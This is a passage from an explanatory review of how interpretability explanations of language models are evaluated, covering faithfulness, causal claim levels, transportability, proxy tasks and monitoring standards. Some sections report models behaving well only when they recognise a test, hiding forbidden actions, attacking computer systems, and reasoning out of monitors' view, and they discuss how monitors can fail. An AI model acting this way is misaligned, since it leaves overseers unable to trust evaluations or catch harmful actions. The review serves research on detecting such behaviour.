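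They therefore distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values for each layer, $s_i$, match the network's activations, $x_i$, over a chosen set of inputs. This distinction deals with Rudin's example, because an explanation based on race could match a recidivism model's outputs but not the steps by which the model combines age and criminal history.

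Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require a mechanistic explanation to be "ontic", meaning it refers only to things that exist. Their example is an explanation in which a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it. This explanation gives a cause at every step, but it fails the requirement because the aether doesn't exist. By this standard, an SAE feature that appears only because of the random seed doesn't belong in a mechanistic explanation, even if it is useful for steering.

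Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a reason to believe that an explanation is ontic, adapted from an argument philosophers use to defend belief in electrons. That argument holds that the success of physics would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network's success on new data would likewise be a miracle if its representations had nothing to do with the world. They also argue that if a researcher's explanation predicts the activations at every layer and holds up under intervention, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if the network were doing something else.

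The second argument is a good reason to prefer explanations that make detailed predictions about every layer, since those are hard to get right by luck. But an explanation can predict well and still be partly false. The gas law predicts pressure very well although its non-interacting molecules don't exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also believe that each network has only one ur-explanation, and the argument from coincidence doesn't establish that. In the tiny XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found 85 working circuits, each with hundreds of readings consistent with its activations. One of these readings may be the real one, but we can't tell which from the activations alone.

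Even a unique explanation would be of little use if nobody could understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that humans can understand most of what matters to a network's behaviour, a view they call explanatory optimism. They acknowledge that they have no argument for it yet and that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed if it is false.

They do accept some simplification. They agree that the right amount of detail depends on what people want to do with an explanation, and quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision. So they allow researchers to leave things out of an explanation, but not to add things that aren't in the network. Philosophers of science call the first abstraction and the second idealisation.

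A circuit can satisfy that condition. The claim "these heads copy the name" omits nearly everything about GPT-2 small and may still be true. But the experiment that supports the claim uses a network in which 118 heads always produce their average output. That network is imaginary, like a pendulum with a weightless string, so researchers have to infer from its behaviour what the real network does.

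### Mechanisms in biology and models in psychology

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) recommend studying large networks the way biologists study organisms. An account of the heart, for example, names its parts and describes how they work together. Biologists trust it because many kinds of evidence support it, not because they have a formula for its error.

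Their main example is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on how the image classifier InceptionV1 detects curves. The researchers generated images that strongly activated each neuron in the first five layers and sorted the neurons into families. They then followed the connections backwards from the curve detectors and found that early layers detect simple edges, which later layers combine into lines and then curves. To check whether the curve detectors responded only to particular curved objects, they tested these neurons on artificial curves, filled and unfilled, in different colours. One of the researchers also used the explanation to set the weights of a new curve detector by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did. A badly wrong explanation would probably have failed this test. The original mechanism uses about 50,000 weights, but the researchers could describe it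 in a few sentences.

Such knowledge can explain failures that routine testing misses. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, would classify an apple as a phone if it had a label reading "phone" stuck on it. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand and to predict for other labels. Highlighting the label as the important part of the image doesn't explain why it outweighs the apple.

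Kästner and Crook argue that a model with 175 billion weights isn't hopelessly complicated, because researchers look for patterns, which often recur, and don't have to examine every weight. They also argue that even if new models arrive faster than anyone can study them, findings may carry over from one model to another. Developers increasingly use similar architectures, and there are theoretical reasons to expect systems that perform the same hard task efficiently to arrive at similar solutions.

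The evidence for the second reply is mixed. The same kinds of attention heads and the same broad steps of an algorithm often reappear in new models, but particular heads and their positions reappear much less reliably. This weakens the comparison with biology. A surgeon expects the next patient's heart to have the same valves in the same places because the two patients have nearly the same genes. Two networks with the same design and training data can still differ because each develops from its own set of random numbers.

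Kästner and Crook accept idealisation as one of the ways scientists make an unfamiliar subject intelligible. Their view mainly changes what counts as good evidence for an explanation. A single score for a circuit would be a start, but confidence would come from different kinds of experiment, each of which could have proved the explanation wrong.

In *Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?*, Budding and Zednik (2024) compare methods such as LIME to psychology without neuroscience, because these methods describe a system's behaviour but don't identify anything inside it that an engineer could change. Studies of what activates a single neuron are like neuroscience without psychology, since they may identify something to change but reveal little about how the whole system will behave. Cognitive scientists try to meet both needs with a cognitive model, a description of a mental process that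 reproduces behaviour and corresponds to causes in the brain.

They see causal abstraction as a promising example of this approach, because a proposed algorithm has to predict the results of swaps as well as the network's ordinary outputs. An algorithm that greatly simplifies the network can still fail this test, as a scientific model should be able to.

Budding and Zednik also warn that a function may be spread across so many layers that no manageable part of the network corresponds to it, and that disabling a part may damage abilities unrelated to the experiment. They add that it is easy to think of ways to add three numbers, but the possible models of how a network predicts the next word may be too many to test.

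Later results raise a more basic problem. A cognitive model is better than a summary of behaviour only if its correspondence with the network's internals is hard to achieve. The proof by Sutter and colleagues implies that this correspondence is trivial to achieve if the map between the model and the internals is unrestricted. With such a map, only the network's behaviour constrains the model, so the model is no better supported than the explanations that Rudin criticised.

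## What should be shown before an explanation is relied on?

A claim based on a match obtained with an unrestricted map is an extreme case of going beyond the evidence. Milder cases are common, partly because verbs like "encodes" and "controls" can mean several things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts such claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's general hierarchy of causal questions.

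### Three levels of causal claim

Claims about a network, and the evidence for them, fall into three levels, from lowest to highest: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at a higher one. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with a chat model's refusals.

An association exists if the activations $h$ help to predict whether the model refuses ($y = 1$):

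$$p(y \mid h) \neq p(y).$$

If a probe can predict refusal from a layer's activations, that is evidence that refusal can be decoded from that layer. It does not show that the layer computes refusal, because something earlier in the network could affect both the activations and the refusal. In one experiment on BERT, researchers removed the information that probes had used to identify parts of speech, and the model predicted words almost as well as before. The label given to a direction in the activations also depends on which examples were compared. If the honest answers in a dataset were also the formal ones, a direction that separates them from the rest could represent either honesty or formality.

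In an intervention, researchers set the activations $h$ to a chosen value $\tilde h$ and compare the resulting probability of refusal, $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$, with the original probability, $p(y)$, where "do" marks the imposed value. A difference shows that changing these activations changes the refusal rate on the tested prompts. It doesn't show that they are the only mechanism for refusal, or that the intervention will work on a new jailbreak (a prompt written to get round the model's refusals).

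A counterfactual concerns a single run. The model has complied with a particular harmful prompt $x_0$, and the question is whether it would have refused if the activations had been different:

$$y_{h \leftarrow \tilde h}(x_0) = 1.$$

An average effect doesn't show how an intervention changed the model's response to each prompt. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 harmful prompts normally and 60 after an intervention. It may still refuse the original 30 plus 30 more, or it may have stopped refusing those 30 and started refusing 60 others. The intervention could therefore have produced refusals on anywhere from 43% to 86% of the 70 prompts the model didn't originally refuse.

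Joshi and colleagues think that patching experiments seldom reach the third level, counterfactuals, because a counterfactual requires a model of what stays fixed when the activation changes. That seems too strict for some questions, since a researcher can repeat a network's run with only one activation changed and see what the answer would have been. The difficulty remains for questions about concepts. Whether the model would have refused "if it had recognised the request as dangerous" depends on which activations would then have been different, which is usually what is in dispute.

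### How often does the wording go too far?

Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. They gave each claim one level for its method and another for its wording, and calculated

$$\text{gap} = \max(0,\ \text{level of wording} - \text{level of method}).$$

Ablation is an intervention, so it provides level 2 evidence. Calling the result "the circuit" is a level 3 claim, because it suggests that no other circuit performs the same function, so the gap between evidence and claim is 1. Using a probe (level 1) to claim that a model "encodes" something (level 3) leaves a gap of 2.

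Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 53.5% had a gap. Papers on circuits had the highest average rate, 64%, and papers on practical applications had the lowest, 35%. Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the papers, so lack of space doesn't explain the strong wording. The study cited Kramár and colleagues' paper on the Gemini probes as one of two examples to follow, because it describes how well the probes work and avoids claims about what the model represents.

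The percentage is quite uncertain. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, classified the claims, while people defined the levels and arranged checks of 43 claims against the original papers. Seven language models then classified all the claims again. Their agreement about wording was 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, below the target of 0.6 that the researchers had set. Claude Opus 4.5 was one of the seven, and it found gaps in only 41.9% of claims when given a fixed prompt. Hedges such as "may encode" did not lower a claim's level. Excusing 12 claims whose gap came only from a conventional verb or the word "the" reduces the original figure to 47%.

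Joshi and colleagues' codebook treats "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but their checklist for other researchers treats it as a claim of association. A probe study that used the word would have the largest possible gap between claim and evidence under the codebook, and none under the checklist. This inconsistency lends some support to their complaint that the field's vocabulary is unsettled. They stress that a gap doesn't make a finding wrong, and several groups had replicated the findings of one strongly worded paper. Someone deciding whether to rely on an explanation should therefore ignore the verb and ask what the researchers changed, what they measured and on which inputs.

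### When does a causal finding carry over?

A carefully worded claim about one set of prompts may still fail on another. In causal research, a finding is transportable if researchers can justify applying it in a new setting, given how that setting differs from the old one. Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed the theory. They draw a diagram of the causes, mark each variable whose mechanism might differ between the settings, and check whether the old experiments, combined with observations of the new setting, are enough to calculate the effect there.

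In a simple case, the settings differ only in how common each kind of prompt $z$ is. With $v$ for the intervention and a star for the new setting,

$$P^*(y \mid do(v)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(v), z)\, P^*(z).$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that a steered model refuses 90% of direct harmful requests and 40% of those disguised as fiction. If 80% of the requests in the test set are direct, it refuses 80% overall. If only 30% are direct in real use, the formula predicts

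$$0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.55.$$

This forecast doesn't require repeating the steering experiment, but it assumes that steering works equally well on each kind of request in both settings and that no other difference matters. Requests in another language would need their own experiment, because the sum includes no figure for them. The theory also requires someone to list the relevant differences. On the Mary and John task, few people would have listed the object that John hands over, yet GPT-2 small nearly always failed when that object was "the keys".

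A model update is harder to allow for because it changes the mechanisms. Full fine-tuning can alter every layer, so every variable in the diagram needs a mark, and the old figures of 90% and 40% can't be relied on without new tests. If the developer froze every layer after the one where the steering takes place, the researcher would only need to find out how the activations at that layer had changed. Developers have one advantage over epidemiologists, which is that they can compare the old weights with the new ones to see exactly which parts of the network changed.

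Joshi and colleagues say that interpretability researchers have largely not adopted these tools. They list as an open question whether the theory can predict, before anyone edits a model, which prompts the edit will work on.

### Rules of inference from neuroscience

Hu and colleagues propose principles for studying artificial networks, drawing on neuroscientists' decades of work on what can be concluded from recording and disturbing brain cells. One principle is that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it, as shown by the way circuit scores change with the type of ablation. The others separate questions that are easy to confuse: whether the network uses a piece of information, what a component does with it, how the components depend on one another, and what stays the same when conditions change.

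A component's importance is different from its function, as songbirds illustrate. Suddenly silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its singing, but a bird with permanent damage to that region recovers. The sudden silencing evidently disturbs other circuits too, so it exaggerates the region's own contribution. In artificial networks, disabling a component often understates its contribution because backup components compensate. Hu and colleagues want researchers to say what operation a component performs, and to predict which later quantities should and should not change when they disturb it.

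Working out how components depend on each other can take several interventions. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons in one part of the motor cortex, on both sides of the brain, are active in a pattern that predicts the movement. After researchers briefly silenced one side, the pattern soon came back. After they silenced both, it had not returned by the end of the wait. These results suggest that either side can hold the plan and restore it to the other. Someone who studies the name mover heads in GPT-2 small could similarly ablate the heads alone, their backups alone, and then both together.

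The last principle, the search for invariants, can lead researchers to change what they study. If only the organisation of the components stays the same, individual components may have been the wrong thing to study. An invariant is a better basis for prediction than a detail of one experiment, but only for the kinds of change that somebody has tried. For example, Gerasimov and colleagues found similar subspaces in SAEs with different seeds, but all of those SAEs described the same GPT-2, so the finding is not evidence that the subspaces would survive fine-tuning.

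### Is practical success enough?

Neel Nanda and colleagues propose judging interpretability methods mainly by their practical results. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes how their team at Google DeepMind gave up on fully reverse-engineering networks and began to organise its work around proxy tasks. A proxy task is a measurable problem in a current model that stands in for a goal nobody can test yet, such as controlling a much more capable model.

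Nanda and colleagues give an example from Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to zero, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The most effective vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The researchers' understanding of the model was very incomplete, but they had shown that the original result was misleading. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult in such experiments to show that steering has revealed how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, rather than caused the bad behaviour as a side effect.

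Their experience with SAEs is another argument for proxy tasks. They spent much of 2024 on SAE research and found some designs that reconstructed activations more accurately, but they couldn't say what a given reconstruction error meant for someone using the SAE. They learned more by trying SAEs on actual problems. SAE probes did worse on changed inputs than they had hoped, but SAEs were useful for discovering things in a model that nobody had thought to look for.

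Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. Nanda and colleagues themselves give the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and so could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. They recommend continuing to look for ways in which success on the proxy could fail to mean success on the goal, and testing on different inputs.

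Both sides therefore want tests on new inputs but disagree about how to choose them. Joshi and colleagues would first state the assumptions under which a method finds the right variable, then check whether those assumptions hold where people will use it. That would be valuable if it identified failures in advance. But they called the failure of SAE probes predictable only after others had found it, and they accept that their framework's predictions still need to be tested. For now, researchers who take the pragmatic approach have the better record of catching their own mistakes. The weakness of their approach is that past success is a developer's only reason to expect a method to keep working after the model or task changes.

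### Can a short explanation be accurate?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that the search for mechanisms will succeed. They compare large models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. A modern model's weights can take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind might be a kilobyte, about a billionth of the size. They argue that if such a short description captured the model's behaviour, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model.

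This is a good argument against a short explanation of everything a model does. It applies much less to explanations of one behaviour, since a few sentences can describe how a model copies a name without describing its knowledge of chemistry. The point about unusual cases applies more widely. Much of a model's complexity handles situations that no simple rule covers. A simplified description is likely to leave those situations out first, and risks often arise in them.

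Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down, starting with patterns across many neurons that researchers can read or adjust. They report using such patterns to make models more honest and harder to attack, and they point out that models often keep much of their behaviour even when researchers remove whole layers. But these patterns are still simplifications. Probes for harmful requests read patterns of this kind, and they had trouble with long prompts, alarming vocabulary and updated models, so top-down methods need the same tests as circuits.

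Another answer to the problem of unusual cases is to claim less but prove it. Some researchers want explanations that are exact on a bounded domain, a precisely defined set of inputs. Consider a tiny network with the output

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x + 1) - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 2).$$

For every $x$ from 0 to 1, the first unit is active and the second is off, so the network computes exactly $2x + 1$ and its output never exceeds 3. This argument covers infinitely many inputs without testing any of them. Outside that range, the explanation can be badly wrong. For example, at $x = 4$ it predicts 9, but the network outputs 3.

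Software can carry out similar proofs for larger networks, though attention makes them much harder because its formula doesn't divide into straight-line pieces. Some domains are small enough to check by running every input. With 100 names, 20 places and 20 objects, the Mary and John template produces 3.96 million sentences, few enough to run through a model as small as GPT-2. Swapping activations between every pair of those sentences would take nearly 16 trillion runs, so an exact claim about the mechanism would probably require a proof. Such a proof would cover what the network does on the whole domain, whereas the guarantee in *Certified Circuits* covers only which components a method selects.

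Bounded proofs are limited because people don't restrict themselves to a template, and nobody can write down the exact set of harmful requests. They are more promising for narrow components, such as a filter with a fixed input format. Changing the relevant weights invalidates the proof, but a program can attempt it again.

### Translating activations into text

Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from trying to explain networks completely. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift towards research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that developers often monitor models by reading their written reasoning, which may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of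 GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to those decisions.

According to Lindsey, a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving feasible. One method comes from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They start with two copies of the model. One learns to describe an activation $h$ in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from the description:

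$$h \;\rightarrow\; \text{text} \;\rightarrow\; \hat h.$$

Training rewards the pair for making $\hat h$ close to $h$. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model took a situation to be a test but did not say so.

This training rewards any description from which the second copy can rebuild the activation, and doesn't directly reward true ones. A fluent sentence could therefore be partly a code that the two copies share. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their audit findings with other methods. Without such checks, a description is at most evidence of association. A researcher could go further by editing the text, rebuilding the activation from the edited version and inserting it into the model to see whether the behaviour changes as the new text implies.

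Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind on deployed models, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. It is reasonable to use an explanation whose error nobody can calculate alongside other safeguards, because a missed warning then does less damage.

### Matching the evidence to the use

How much evidence an explanation needs depends on what happens if it is wrong. The table lists suggested minimum standards for four uses, based on the experiments and arguments so far.

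| Use | What to show first | What to repeat after a model update |
|---|---|---|
| Generating hypotheses | The pattern is clearer than in random directions or an untrained copy of the network | Nothing, while it remains a guess; the original comparison, before building on it |
| Debugging one failure | Changing the suspected component corrects the failing prompt and close variants, comparable changes elsewhere do not, and other behaviour stays intact | The failing prompt, its variants, the comparison changes and the checks for side effects |
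| Monitoring a deployed model | Detection and false-alarm rates at a fixed threshold, on realistic inputs that include long, unusual and deliberately evasive ones | False alarms on harmless prompts and detection on labelled harmful ones, followed by a new threshold or a refitted probe if either has changed |
| Supporting a safety claim | Interventions that allow for backup components, tests that separate rival explanations, successful predictions on new kinds of input, and agreement with behavioural tests | All of these, except where the developer can show that the changed weights cannot affect the result |

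Someone looking for hypotheses can use explanations that are often wrong, since the next experiment will expose a bad guess. Debugging needs an intervention, but the explanation doesn't have to be unique or general. If an engineer repairs the fault without side effects, it hardly matters that another circuit diagram would have led to the same repair.

A monitor can work from an association alone, provided that the association persists and nobody trains the model to lower the monitor's score. But when harmful requests are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of those and flags 1% of the rest. In a million requests, it will raise 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. The developer needs either a much lower false-alarm rate or a second check on flagged requests, as in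 the Gemini cascade. Monitors also have a short published track record. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

Safety claims are the most demanding because they concern things that did not happen in testing. If $n$ independent tests produce no failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about

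$$\frac{3}{n},$$

so a developer needs roughly 30,000 clean tests to support a rate below one in 10,000. Even then, the result applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. An explanation could extend the claim by giving a reason why the model will behave similarly elsewhere, but the explanation then needs its own evidence from inputs of the new kind.

These tests can take longer than the fine-tuning that makes them necessary. A developer can start with the quick ones, such as scoring a stored set of harmless prompts, and stop if they fail. If they pass, it is worth running the rest, but until those are complete, the safety claim applies only to the old model.
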